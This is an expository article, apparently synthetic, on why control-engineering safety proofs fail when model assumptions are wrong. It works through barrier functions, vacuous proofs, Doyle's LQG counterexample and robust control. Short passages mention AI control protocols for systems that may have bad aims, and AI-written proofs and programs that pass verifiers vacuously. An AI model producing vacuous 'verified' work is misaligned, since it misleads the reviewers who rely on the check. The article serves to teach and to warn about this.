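# When the assumptions behind a safety guarantee are wrong about the world

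## What a safety guarantee says and what it assumes

A safety guarantee is a proved statement that a system will behave acceptably as long as stated assumptions hold. Control engineers prove such statements about machines such as cars, drones and robot arms. Each proof is about a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings, and no model matches the real system exactly. A mismatch in the model's parameters, structure or noise is called model misspecification. It can cause a machine to crash even if the proof of its safety contains no mistakes.

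A safety guarantee has the form "if the assumptions A hold, then the safe behaviour G follows." If A turns out to be false, this conditional is still true, because a false premise cannot refute it, and a reviewer who rechecks the proof will find no error. But the theorem can no longer be used to predict whether G will hold. The machine may stay safe, through luck or because its designers were cautious, or it may hit something.

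Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, distinguish an abstract guarantee, which is a property of a model, from an operational guarantee, which is a property of a real machine in its real environment. Engineers often use the same name for both. If the model has the abstract property, and the assumptions hold for this pairing of model and machine, then the machine has the operational property. Engineers can use mathematics to determine whether the model has the property, but they have to observe the world to find out whether the assumptions hold. Li and colleagues therefore count something as an assumption only if an observation could show it to be false, which rules out phrases like "the environment behaves reasonably".

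*Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) presents safety proofs for self-driving cars, written in a logic for reasoning about software that controls continuous motion. The proofs assume, among other things, that the car never rolls backwards and that its lower-level controls accurately produce whatever acceleration the safety software requests. According to the paper, once the car is on the road, the proofs are only as good as the models that contain these assumptions. Better mathematics cannot remove this dependence because, as Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) write in their review *Safe Learning in Robotics*, safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the formal statement of the problem.

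### A cart, a wall and a safe set

A cart rolling towards a wall illustrates how these guarantees work. The cart, including its brake, is the plant, the physical system that a controller acts on. Its state is the set of numbers that describe it at a given moment, here its distance p from the wall and its speed v towards the wall. The controller is the rule that maps the state to a command, here a braking deceleration a between zero and a maximum u. The model is the pair of equations for how the state changes, ṗ = −v and v̇ = −a, where the dot means "rate of change of". The general form is ẋ = f(x, a), where x is the whole state and f gives its rate of change from the current state and command.

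Under full braking the cart loses u of speed every second, so it stops after v/u seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it travels v²/(2u) before stopping. It can stop in time if p is at least that distance. Braking at 5 m/s² from 10 m/s, the cart takes two seconds and 10 metres to stop. From 20 m/s it needs 40 metres.

Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, uses the same cart to warn against treating every state short of a collision as safe. A cart moving at 10 m/s and 8 metres from the wall will hit it at about 4.5 m/s even with the brake fully on. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, distinguish the constraint set from a safe set. The constraint set contains all states that meet the requirement now, which for the cart means p ≥ 0. A safe set is a part of the constraint set that the controller can keep the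 system inside for all future time. The cart's largest safe set contains the states with p ≥ v²/(2u). When Wang and colleagues computed the safe set for a model car on a race track, it shrank inward from the track's edges as the car sped up, for the same reason that the cart needs more room at 20 m/s.

The property "once inside, always inside" is called forward invariance. A set is forward invariant under a particular controller if every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it for all future time. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) distinguishes this from controlled invariance, which requires only that some controller can keep the system in the set. The cart's safe set is controlled invariant, because full braking always keeps the cart in it, but it is not forward invariant under a controller that never brakes. Test runs cannot establish forward invariance, because it covers every starting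 point in the set and all future time. Kim points out that if nobody has proved the property, a system that has succeeded a million times can still fail on the next run.

### The barrier-function condition

Nobody can check infinitely many trajectories one by one. A barrier function replaces that task with a check at each state. It is a function h of the state that is non-negative on the safe set, and the controller limits how fast h may fall so that it never becomes negative. For the cart a natural choice is

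h = p − v²/(2u),

which is the spare distance, in metres, that would remain after an emergency stop. At 10 m/s and 20 metres from the wall, h is 10.

The mathematician Nagumo found in the 1940s that, for a smooth h and under a mild technical condition, it is enough to look at the edge of the set. If h is not falling at any state where h = 0, no trajectory can cross. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the modern version, which applies inside the set as well:

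ḣ ≥ −α(h).

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes as the system moves, and α is a function the designer chooses. α(h) must be zero when h is zero and must increase with h. Far from the edge α(h) is large, so h may fall quickly. Near the edge h may fall only slowly, and at the edge it must not fall at all. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, with γ positive. If γ = 0.5 per second, a spare distance of 10 metres is still at least 6 metres one second later.

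For the cart, working out ḣ from the model gives −v(1 − a/u), and the condition becomes a rule for the brake:

a ≥ u(1 − γh/v).

With v = 10 m/s, u = 5 m/s² and γ = 0.5, the rule requires no braking at 30 metres from the wall, at least 2.5 m/s² at 20 metres, and the full 5 m/s² at 10 metres. A larger γ lets the cart brake later and harder. In practice, engineers often use the rule as a safety filter on another controller's commands. The filter passes a command if it satisfies the inequality and otherwise substitutes the closest command that does.

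For h to count as a barrier function, every state in the safe set must have at least one permitted command that satisfies the inequality. The cart meets this condition because full braking makes ḣ exactly zero. Kim insists that engineers check the condition against the machine's real limits, and complains that some published guarantees assume a safe controller exists when they were supposed to prove it.

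Ames and colleagues mention that the condition can help a real system recover if noise or modelling errors push it out of its safe set. If permitted commands still satisfy the inequality there, the controller will drive the system back. This doesn't work for the cart, because h is negative outside its safe set. The inequality then requires h to rise, which happens only if the cart brakes harder than u.

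### What the cart's guarantee takes for granted

The argument so far is correct, and it is about a cart in a model. For a real cart with a 10-metre stopping distance, the conclusion holds only under these conditions:

- The brake delivers 5 m/s² whenever the controller asks for it, at every speed, with every load and on every stretch of floor.
- It does so instantly. The model has no time in it for a computer to calculate, for a signal to travel or for brake pads to bite.
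- The controller knows the exact position and speed of the cart at every moment.
- The wall stays where it is. (If the obstacle were another car, its braking distance would matter too.)

Other assumptions are less visible. The floor must be level, nothing can push the cart from behind, and the controller must act continuously. A digital controller acts at intervals, and the cart keeps moving in between. The cart must also start inside the safe set. Li and colleagues found that many published safety results likewise hold only for a declared region of starting states, and later users may mistake them for guarantees that hold everywhere.

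### Kinds of misspecification

These conditions can fail in different ways. A parameter error means the equations have the right form but contain a wrong number, as when the brake manages 4 m/s² and the model has 5. A structural error means the equations omit something, such as the delay before the brake acts or the slope of the floor. A measurement error means the controller uses a position or speed that differs from the true one, even if the equations are perfect. An error about the operating environment means the model suited the place its designers had in mind, but the machine is now somewhere else, such as on a wet floor or in front of a moving wall.

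These categories overlap. A wet floor, for example, also changes a parameter because it weakens the braking. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Brunke and colleagues describe adaptive control, in which the controller re-estimates unknown parameters while the machine runs. Engineers must know the form of the uncertainty in advance. If the equations contain no delay, re-estimating the brake's strength cannot add one, and the estimate will just drift to whatever value makes the delay least visible. In robust control, engineers instead set a bound on the unknown dynamics and noise beforehand and design for everything within it, so they need to trust the bound. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, warns that small errors in following a planned path do not prove that the model is valid.

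Engineers do not state all these assumptions with equal care. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024 and labelled each by its subject, sometimes with several labels. Assumptions about the model accounted for 53.8% of the labels. Sensing and perception together accounted for only 8.5%, although a controller with a wrong position estimate can hardly keep the machine safe. The true share may be somewhat higher, since the survey could have counted some assumptions about sensors under its broad label for modelling abstractions. Assumptions about sensing can be made explicit, as in one surveyed proof that requires at most k of any m consecutive sensor readings to go missing, a condition an engineer can test on a real machine.

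*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) uses the term "operational design domain" for the whole set of assumptions under which a safety check is valid, including the dynamics, the range of disturbances and the perception system.

### Worst-case and probabilistic guarantees

Designers know that their numbers are uncertain, and they have two main ways of building the uncertainty into the theorem.

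A worst-case guarantee holds for every model or disturbance in a specified range, called the uncertainty set. Suppose the cart's brake delivers somewhere between 4 and 6 m/s². The designer has to plan for 4, so at 10 m/s the cart needs 12.5 metres to stop instead of the 10 it would need at an assumed 5 m/s². The additional 2.5 metres are an example of conservatism, performance that the designer gives up to cover a larger uncertainty set. In return, the guarantee still holds if the brake delivers up to 1 m/s² less than the assumed 5. Some of the methods that Wang and colleagues describe treat the disturbance as an opponent in a game that always picks the most harmful value in the set.

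A probabilistic guarantee allows failures at a limited rate. Suppose instead that the engineers model the braking deceleration as a normal distribution with a mean of 5 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². The cart stops within 12.5 metres if the brake achieves at least 4 m/s², which happens in about 97.7% of stops, so about 23 stops in every thousand end in a collision. The designer may find this rate acceptable for a cart full of sand but not for one with passengers, and the rate is correct only if the distribution is accurate. The worst-case guarantee needs no distribution, but it doesn't cover a brake that delivers 3.9 m/s².

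Probabilities are also easy to misread. Fisher (2023), a computer scientist at the University of Manchester, asked in his talk *Our assumptions will very likely be wrong; the unexpected will probably occur* what it means that a robot "will succeed in digging the hole 73% of the time". The answer depends on whether the engineers simplified the physics of sand, what they counted as digging and as success, and whether they assumed that the future will resemble the runs they happened to observe.

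Li and colleagues recommend at least separating the chance in the data used to build a system from the chance in each run. Such a guarantee has two numbers, a confidence level and a failure rate. With 95% confidence and a 1% failure rate, if engineers repeated the whole data collection many times, at least 95% of the repetitions would produce a system that stays safe on at least 99% of its runs. Many of the surveyed papers replace random variation with a fixed bound, and it is often unclear how much protection against chance that bound provides.

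### Safety cases and AI control protocols

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, which take this approach (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). A proof can serve as evidence in a safety case, but the manufacturer must also show that the proof's assumptions hold for the vehicle on the road.

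An AI control protocol is a set of restrictions and checks that developers put around an AI system to keep its use safe even if the system has bad aims. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) places control among the tools for systems already in use, alongside risk assessment and safe development. The argument for relying on such a protocol depends on assumptions about what the AI system can and cannot do, and those assumptions may be wrong.

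## Proofs that succeed because the model leaves out the danger

A correct proof provides no assurance of safety if its assumptions already contain the conclusion or rule out every situation in which the controller could fail. Such a proof succeeds however bad the controller is. Logicians call a statement proved this way vacuous. For example, "every unicorn in this room is tame" is vacuously true of any room without unicorns.

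### A theorem that assumes its conclusion

Kim wrote a deliberately empty theorem to show the pattern. It assumes that some controller keeps the system inside a set C from every starting point in C, and concludes that C is forward invariant under this controller. The two statements mean the same thing, so the proof takes one line. Kim complains that papers on barrier functions often have the same structure with more mathematics in between. These papers cite the standard theorem, which begins "if h is a barrier function", without checking that their own h is one.

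Kim therefore distinguishes candidate barrier functions from valid ones. A candidate is any smooth function that is non-negative only in states that meet the safety requirement at that moment. Engineers can write one from geometry alone, for example by taking the squared distance to an obstacle's center and subtracting the square of its radius. A candidate is valid only if, at every state in the claimed safe set, some permitted command satisfies the barrier inequality. The theorem applies only to valid functions.

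### Why "position is non-negative" is not a safe set

The obvious candidate for a cart approaching a wall is h = p, its distance from the wall. Kim tests it on a double integrator, a machine whose command sets its acceleration and so affects its position only after two integrations. Kim places the machine at the wall, p = 0, moving into it at the speed of light, with an acceleration limit of 1. This state satisfies p ≥ 0, so anyone who assumes that a safe controller exists for that set has to call the machine safe, although it will be through the wall an instant later. Even a millimetre per second would be too fast at the wall, because no bounded acceleration can cancel a speed instantly.

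The candidate h = p has another problem. Its rate of change is −v, which doesn't contain the brake command, so the barrier inequality gives the controller no instruction about braking. Engineers get around this with a high-order barrier function. They apply the condition a second time, to the quantity κp − v, where κ is a positive gain that they choose. For the cart this gives

a ≥ 2κv − κ²p.

The formula now includes the brake command a, but its guarantee holds only if the brakes can supply the deceleration it requires. Suppose the cart approaches at 10 m/s, can brake at no more than 5 m/s², and brakes only as hard as the rule requires. With κ = 1 per second, braking begins 20 metres from the wall, the required deceleration peaks at about 3.7 m/s², and the cart never reaches the wall. With κ = 2, braking begins at 10 metres, exactly the distance needed to stop at full braking, but the rule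 starts with gentle braking. About 0.2 seconds later, it requires more than 5 m/s². By then the cart is 8.2 metres from the wall, moving at 9.5 m/s, and needs 9.0 metres to stop. Even with the brake fully on from that moment, it hits the wall at about 2.8 m/s.

The lower gain isn't always safe either. If the cart approaches at 20 m/s with κ = 1, the required deceleration peaks at about 7.4 m/s², and the cart crashes too.

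### Controllers that run out of permitted commands

Many safety filters choose their substitute command by solving a small optimisation problem at every time step, with the barrier inequality as a constraint. If no permitted command satisfies the inequality, the problem has no solution, so the controller is undefined in that state and the safety theorem no longer applies. Designers have to prove that the problem will always remain solvable, a property called recursive feasibility, but Kim writes that they often neglect it. A designer can remove this difficulty from the proof by assuming unlimited commands, but the proof then applies only to a machine that can, for example, brake with unlimited force.

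Kim simulated a double integrator with an acceleration limit of 5 m/s² among ten circular obstacles, with 100 random trials per setting. With gains of 1 or 2, there were no collisions at any speed limit from 1 to 5 m/s, though these settings have not been proved safe. With a gain of 5, the system collided in 50% of trials at a speed limit of 1 m/s and in 82% at 3 m/s. The optimisation became infeasible in at most 8% of trials at any setting, so an engineer who relied on solver failures as a warning would have missed most of the collisions.

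*On the Degree of Safety* gives a procedure for telling apart the two possible causes of an infeasible problem. The first step is to check whether any controller could keep the machine in the set. If none could, the infeasibility is intrinsic, and no choice of h or α will help. The paper simulates a double integrator in a corridor, with a gain of 4. Raising the gain to 8 when the optimisation first failed made it solvable again for a while, but the machine still left the corridor. Even maximum braking from the start failed, because no controller could have kept the machine in the corridor from that starting state. The fix was to shrink the claimed safe set by the stopping distance.

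If some controller could keep the machine in the set, the infeasibility comes from the choice of h or α, and a different choice may fix it. Kim advises that a low gain makes the inequality easier to satisfy, but *On the Degree of Safety* gives an example in which doubling the gain makes it satisfiable. Both can be right. In a given state inside the set, a higher gain loosens the basic inequality, but the looser rule later lets a machine with inertia get near the wall too fast to slow down in time. Engineers therefore can't establish validity by adjusting the gain in a "cautious" direction, and have to check the inequality over the whole set.

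### Demonstrations on machines that stay put

Some published demonstrations succeed because the chosen machine could hardly fail. Kim calls a system passively safe if it stays in its safe set when the controller does nothing. One example is a single integrator, a model in which the command sets the velocity directly, so a zero command stops the robot at once. Engineers often model robot arms this way because a fast low-level controller tracks the commanded joint velocities.

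In Kim's simulations, single integrators and a three-joint arm never collided under a barrier-function controller. They also never collided under a naive rule that only required the next predicted position to be free of obstacles. The double integrator collided in 87% to 93% of trials under a comparable rule. Success on a passively safe robot is poor evidence for a barrier function, since a much cruder method does equally well.

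Kim describes a common argument that hides this gap. Researchers state their theory for general machines, propose a geometric candidate, put it into an optimisation-based controller and conclude that the system is safe. In their experiments, however, they model the robot as a single integrator.

Standing still does not keep a robot safe when obstacles can move into it. Kim trained a simulated single-integrator robot to cross a crowd of 20 moving obstacles and ran 500 test episodes per condition. The robot collided in 19.4% of episodes. Adding a barrier-function penalty to its training reward lowered this to 15.6%, and filtering the original robot's commands with a barrier-function controller lowered it to 10.8%. With both, the robot still collided in 9.8% of episodes. Kim's explanation is that several constraints can conflict when the robot's speed is limited, and that the controller acts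 at intervals while the theory assumes continuous time.

### How to prove a faulty car safe

The errors so far concern what a machine can do. Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022), in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, studied errors in how a model describes the surroundings and the other software. They worked with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about software controlling continuous motion, and with a car that must stop for stationary obstacles in its lane. Their model repeats four steps:

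1. The environment places an obstacle anywhere ahead, provided the car could still brake in time.
2. The ordinary driving software requests any acceleration within its limits.
3. The safety controller passes the request on or replaces it with hard braking.
4. The car moves for up to a fixed interval.

The proviso in step 1 is reasonable, because no controller can avoid an obstacle that appears directly in front of a moving car. But the logic discards every run that breaks the proviso, so the theorem covers only the remaining runs.

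The faulty controller checks that the car cannot reach the obstacle during the next interval, even at maximum acceleration. It doesn't check whether the car can stop afterwards. Suppose the car is standing 1 metre from an obstacle, the interval is 1 second, the maximum acceleration is 2 m/s² and ordinary braking is 3 m/s². At full acceleration the car would cover exactly 1 metre, so the check passes. The driving software then requests an acceleration of 1.8 m/s². One second later the car has moved 0.9 metres and is travelling at 1.8 m/s. It needs 0.54 metres to stop, but the obstacle is only 0.1 metres away.

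On a road, this car would hit the obstacle. In the model, the environment begins the next round by placing the obstacle again, at least 0.54 metres ahead of the car. Every run in which the obstacle stayed where it was violates this condition, so the proof excludes it. In the remaining runs, the obstacle has jumped forward, out of the car's way. KeYmaera X correctly accepts the proof, but the proof does not cover the stationary obstacle that the controller was meant to handle. Selvaraj and colleagues call this an exploiting controller, one that depends on a friendly environment.

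Their other error is the unchallenged controller, where the model also assumes that the driving software never requests an acceleration that would carry the car further than its braking distance in one interval. The obstacle is always at least that far away, so the car cannot reach it whatever the safety controller does. Selvaraj and colleagues deleted the safety controller from the model and KeYmaera X could still prove that the car never passes the obstacle, so the proof gives no information about the controller.

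### Conditions that exclude the two errors

A proof about a repeating loop uses a loop invariant, a property that is true at the start, stays true after every round and implies the requirement. The faulty proof used the invariant "the car has not passed the obstacle", which is too weak because it is also true of a car that is 0.1 metres from the obstacle and can't stop.

To exclude exploiting controllers, Selvaraj and colleagues add a condition on the invariant. In every state the invariant allows, the model must permit all the environment behavior that the engineers intend to cover. Here, that means the obstacle may stay put or move away. The weak invariant fails this condition. A stronger invariant passes, which requires the car's stopping distance under ordinary braking to be no more than its distance from the obstacle. This invariant has the same form as the cart's safe set. The faulty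 controller doesn't preserve it, so the proof now correctly fails.

To exclude unchallenged controllers, the model must contain at least one state within the invariant from which, without the controller's intervention, the environment and the driving software can together break the invariant and the car's motion fails to restore it. This requirement is weak because it shows only that the controller is sometimes needed in the model. The ordinary proof must still show that the controller acts correctly.

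Selvaraj and colleagues also repaired the controller by making it check that the car could still stop after accelerating. In the example, the repaired controller passes on a request to accelerate only if the car has at least 1.67 metres of free road. The car has 1 metre, so the controller brakes. The repaired model meets both conditions with the stronger invariant. With the weak invariant, KeYmaera X accepts both the faulty and the repaired controllers, so nobody could tell from the verdict which one was faulty.

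The conditions still depend on which behaviours engineers choose to include in the model of the environment, and in this example they include no obstacle that moves towards the car. Checking the assumptions while the car drives wouldn't make the faulty design safe either, because the car would already have accelerated by the time the obstacle violated them.

### Vacuous proofs written by AI

AI systems now write many computer-checked proofs, and the same failure occurs in them. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, describe a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integral, written in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The source lists the zeros in one quarter of the complex plane in order of distance from the origin. The Lean version instead assumed a list of all these zeros in which the real parts always increase. No such list exists, because some zeros have real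 parts arbitrarily close to zero, so whichever zero comes first, another has a smaller real part. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so Lean accepted the proof. Every language model that compared the statement with its source accepted it too.

A mechanical check exposed the error. It replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and tests whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the proof never depended on the conclusion. The idea is the same as deleting the safety controller. But on a set of 617 statements from research-level mathematics, Mei and Douglas found that 8 of the 12 alarms from their vacuity checks were false.

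A program can also pass verification because nobody stated what it should do. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They reproduced a published method on a standard set of coding tasks, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of the samples. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, the clause that states what must be true of a program's output. Only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately defined specification. Dafny therefore established much less than a reader would expect from "99% verified". It still proved that the programs terminate, among other things, and a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification.

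Requiring a specification helps only if the specification is correct. Vempaty and colleagues' own system made every program refer to a specification, but 11% to 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an AI agent wrote its own specifications for 500 real software problems, and 56% of them passed an audit. The agent did no better with these specifications than without any. With correct formal specifications, it solved 95% of the problems, up from 85%.

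### The theorems are sound, but their hypotheses need checking

Defenders of barrier functions can reply that none of this refutes the mathematics. Kim agrees, calling the standard theorem correct but conditional. The fault lies with people who use the theorem's conclusion without checking its hypotheses.

Checking that every state in a safe set has a safe command is hard but possible. In *Braking within Barriers*, Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar (2025) built a controller to stop a car from spinning when it brakes with its left and right wheels on different surfaces. They start with a simple backup controller that respects the brakes' limits, and a small set of states that it provably keeps the car in. They then add every state from which the backup controller would bring the car into this set within a fixed time without breaking a safety limit on the way. Every state in the enlarged set has a safe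 command because the backup controller supplies one. They note that earlier papers often designed such sets by physical intuition and did not necessarily verify them. Their own method requires the driver to change the steering angle slowly, and they tested it only in simulation.

For authors who want to claim safety honestly, Kim has a short checklist:

- State the claim precisely, including the safe set, the states in which the claim applies, and whether it holds continuously or only at the moments when the controller acts.
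- Call a function a candidate if its only support is heuristic, and don't invoke the theorem for it.
- Show that permitted commands satisfying the inequality exist throughout the states covered by the claim.

The checklist would catch the cart with too high a gain but not the car whose obstacle jumps out of the way, because a controller can pass every item when the model already excludes the dangerous runs. To catch cases like the car, engineers also need tests like those of Selvaraj and colleagues, which check whether the proof would fail if the controller were bad.

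## Errors in the dynamics, from wrong gains to omitted effects

A real brake, unlike the one in the cart's model, needs time to act. Suppose it takes 0.2 seconds, and the controller orders an emergency stop at 10 m/s when the wall is exactly 10 metres away. The cart travels 2 metres before it starts to slow down, which leaves 8 metres, and as in Kim's example, it hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. Every number in the model is correct, including the brake's deceleration of 5 m/s², but the model omits the delay before braking starts.

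The same delay can be harmless under a gentler controller. Under the barrier rule with γ = 0.5 per second, a cart at 10 m/s starts braking 30 metres from the wall and stays in its safe set despite the delay. With γ = 5 per second, it starts braking at 12 metres and hits the wall at about 3.1 m/s. The theorem covers both values of γ, so it gives a designer no reason to prefer 0.5.

Designers who know the delay can allow for it by applying the barrier condition to the state the cart will be in when the command takes effect. At 10 m/s, this means requiring 12 metres of free floor instead of 10. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) adds that a safety filter cannot affect the machine during the initial delay, because the commands for that period have already gone out. The machine has to stay safe without the filter until then. The allowance also has to be large enough.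 If the designer allows for 0.2 seconds and the actual delay is 0.3, the cart still hits the wall at about 3.2 m/s.

### Gain and phase margins

An emergency stop is a single action, but most controllers make corrections many times a second, each in response to the effect of the last. An error in the dynamics can make each correction overshoot by more than the one before. The feedback loop is then unstable, and the growing swings will normally carry the machine out of any safe set.

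Engineers describe a loop's tolerance for such errors with two margins. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the plant's response to commands can differ from the model before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is how much further a sine wave could lag, in degrees of a cycle, before the loop became unstable, measured at the frequency where the wave returns from a trip round the loop at its original size. If that frequency is ω radians per second, a delay of τ seconds adds a lag of ωτ radians, so the longest tolerable delay is the phase margin in radians divided by ω.

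Suppose a robot moves towards a mark at a speed of K times the remaining distance. Without delay, it is stable for every positive K, so its gain margin is unlimited. With K = 2 per second, the critical frequency is 2 radians per second and the phase margin is 90 degrees, or 1.57 radians, so the robot tolerates delays of up to about 0.79 seconds. With K = 8 it tolerates only about 0.2 seconds. An unlimited gain margin therefore doesn't guarantee that the robot will remain stable if its motors respond late.

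### Doyle's counterexample

In the 1960s and 1970s, many control theorists worked on linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. The designer specifies a linear model of the plant, a quadratic cost for errors and effort, and the strength of the random noise. The method then gives the controller with the lowest expected cost. This controller combines an optimal state estimator (a Kalman filter), which infers the whole state from noisy measurements, with an optimal rule that turns the estimate into a command. If the model is accurate, the controlled system is provably stable.

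The first realistic applications of LQG control went badly. Safonov and Fan (1997), in their *Editorial* on the history of stability margins, describe a classified design study in which an LQG controller made a simulated Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. A study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft also gave disappointing results. Safonov and Fan believe the designers had paid too little attention to stability margins.

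If the controller measures the full state and needs no estimator, the optimal rule keeps the system stable even when the plant's response to each command is as little as half of what the model predicts, or larger by any factor. It also tolerates phase errors of up to 60 degrees. Many people hoped that similar margins would hold with an estimator. In 1978 John Doyle showed with a small counterexample that the margins can then become, as Safonov and Fan put it, vanishingly small.

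Doyle's plant has two states:

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

ẋ₂ = x₂ + mu + w

Here u is the command and w is random noise of strength σ. The controller measures only x₁, with measurement noise of strength 1. The true input gain is m, and the model uses m = 1. The controller is designed to minimise the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a large q means tight control.

The optimal command is −f times the sum of the two estimated states, with f = 2 + √(4 + q). The estimator corrects each estimate by d times the difference between the measured and the predicted x₁, with d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Together, the plant and the controller have four states, and a polynomial of degree four determines whether their deviations die out. Stability requires all its coefficients to be positive. Only the last two depend on m, which gives two conditions:

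d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

1 + (1 − m)df > 0

When q = σ = 60, both square roots are 8, so f = d = 10 and df = 100. The first condition becomes 16 + 200(m − 1) > 0, so m must be above 0.92. The second becomes 1 + 100(1 − m) > 0, so m must be below 1.01. If the plant responds to commands more than 1% more strongly than the model predicts, the optimal controller destabilises it.

These conditions are necessary for stability but not sufficient, so a value of m that meets both can still make the system unstable. The complete test for a polynomial of this degree raises the lower limit on m to about 0.93 and leaves the upper limit at 1.01.

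The instability can also be slow. With m = 1.02 and time in seconds, a deviation doubles about every 16 seconds, so a test lasting a few seconds might not reveal it. Choosing milder values of q and σ helps only a little. Both f and d are at least 4, so df is at least 16 and the design never tolerates an excess of more than 6.25%.

When both states are measured, the same plant under the same rule, f = 10, is stable for every m above 0.2. The fragility comes from the estimator, which has no measurement of x₂ and infers it from a model in which each command has exactly the assumed effect. When m differs from 1, the error in the estimate depends on the controller's own commands, which are in turn based on that estimate.

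The example is arguably contrived, since the plant is unstable by itself and the same noise enters both states, and not all LQG designs have such small margins. For this plant, engineers can recover nearly all of the full-state margins by designing the estimator as if the noise were extremely strong and entered only along with the command. This noise model is deliberately false, so the controller is no longer optimal for the real noise, but the controller tolerates much larger errors in m. Doyle's point was that the optimality proof guarantees no margin, so designers have to check the margins of each design separately.

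### Uncertainty sets and the small-gain condition

In robust control, engineers often describe the uncertainty set by a multiplicative error, which means that the true response at each frequency is the model's response times (1 + Δ). They don't know Δ, only a limit ℓ on its size. This limit can vary with frequency and is usually small for slow signals and large for fast ones, where models leave out effects such as flexing parts and motor lag.

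Let T be the factor by which the loop, according to the model, amplifies a signal from the target to the output. If the loop is stable in the model, and Δ is itself stable, the small-gain condition guarantees stability for every plant in the set as long as

|T| × ℓ < 1 at every frequency.

For example, if |T| is 2 at some frequency, a 40% model error there is acceptable because 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, which is below 1. A 60% error gives 1.2, so the guarantee no longer holds. A disturbance caused by the model error travels round the loop and returns multiplied by at most |T| × ℓ, so it shrinks on every trip if that product is below 1.

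The condition explains Doyle's result. In the example with f = d = 10, the size of T is 100 for very slow signals, so the largest tolerable error is 1%, a limit that calculating the optimal cost would not have revealed.

The guarantee also depends on the shape of the set. The small-gain condition considers only the size of Δ, not its direction, so it certifies Doyle's controller only for m between 0.99 and 1.01, although the true range begins at about 0.93. It excludes the values between 0.93 and 0.99 because an error of the same size in another direction would be dangerous.

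For the robot with K = 2, a designer who uses the crude bound ℓ = ωτ on the effect of a delay can certify delays of up to 0.5 seconds. If the designer instead uses the exact size of the error that a delay causes, 2|sin(ωτ/2)|, the same condition certifies delays of up to about 0.74 seconds. The real limit for this plant and controller is 0.79 seconds.

A set can also have a shape that leaves out the dangerous error. Imagine a machine with two commands and two outputs, where each command drives its own output and the second command also has a strong effect on the first output:

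ẋ₁ = −x₁ + u₁ + 50u₂

ẋ₂ = −x₂ + u₂

With the feedback u₁ = −x₁ and u₂ = −x₂, the loop stays stable when either feedback gain, or both, are multiplied by any positive number. But if the first command also enters the second equation, scaled by a factor ε, the loop becomes unstable once 50ε exceeds 4, which is when ε exceeds 8%. An uncertainty set that varies only the gains leaves out this coupling, so the design looks extremely robust when analyzed with that set.

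*Practical Robustness Measures in Multivariable Control System Analysis* (Lehtomaki, 1981) introduced a "crossfeed margin" for errors of this type. The thesis proves that tests using both the size and the structure of the model error can guarantee stability under larger errors than tests using size alone. That guarantee depends on the structural information being correct. Lehtomaki distinguishes how close a model is to instability, which can be calculated exactly, from whether the tolerated errors include the ones an engineer should expect. Judging the latter requires understanding the physical machine and how its model was built. Lehtomaki complains that "there is no 'truth in modelling' law in systems theory", so models seldom come with a statement of where they stop being accurate.

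### What conservatism costs

An engineer who doubts that the uncertainty set contains the real plant can make the set larger. For the cart, suppose the designer knows only that the brake delay is between 0 and 0.5 seconds. At 10 m/s the guarantee now requires 15 metres of free floor. If the true delay is 0.2 seconds, 3 of those metres are unnecessary. A cart 13 metres from the wall could stop with a metre to spare, but no command meets the worst-case condition.

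Kamaldar (2026), in *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty*, describes this problem for safety filters in general. As the uncertainty bounds grow, the set of commands that the filter can certify shrinks and can become empty. The solver then fails even though a safe command exists. Before that point, the machine always brakes earlier or moves more slowly than it needs to, even in good conditions.

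Extreme caution can defeat the purpose of having a controller. Lehtomaki notes that if a plant is stable on its own, the most robust controller is no feedback at all. Having no feedback cannot destabilise the plant, but it also cannot make the plant follow a target or reject a disturbance.

Kamaldar's alternative is a form of adaptive control in which the estimator responds to how close the machine is to the edge of its safe set. The paper proves that this method permits every command that the worst-case method permits. In simulation, it handled a car with unknown drag, a drifting robot and a drone flying through a narrow gate in an unknown crosswind. But the proof assumes that the unknown parameters are constant, that they enter the equations linearly and that the designer knows a bound on them. It also assumes that the effect of the command is known, so the theorem doesn't cover an error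 in the input gain, as in Doyle's example, or a brake delay.

### Adaptive controllers with stability proofs

Omitted dynamics had already caused a crisis for adaptive control in the early 1980s. By the end of the 1970s, several groups had proved that controllers that adjust their own gains are stable on a plant with unknown parameters. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, pointed out that all these proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree. This is roughly the number of successive lags between the command and the output. Real machines have extra fast lags that nobody models, so the assumption is practically never true.

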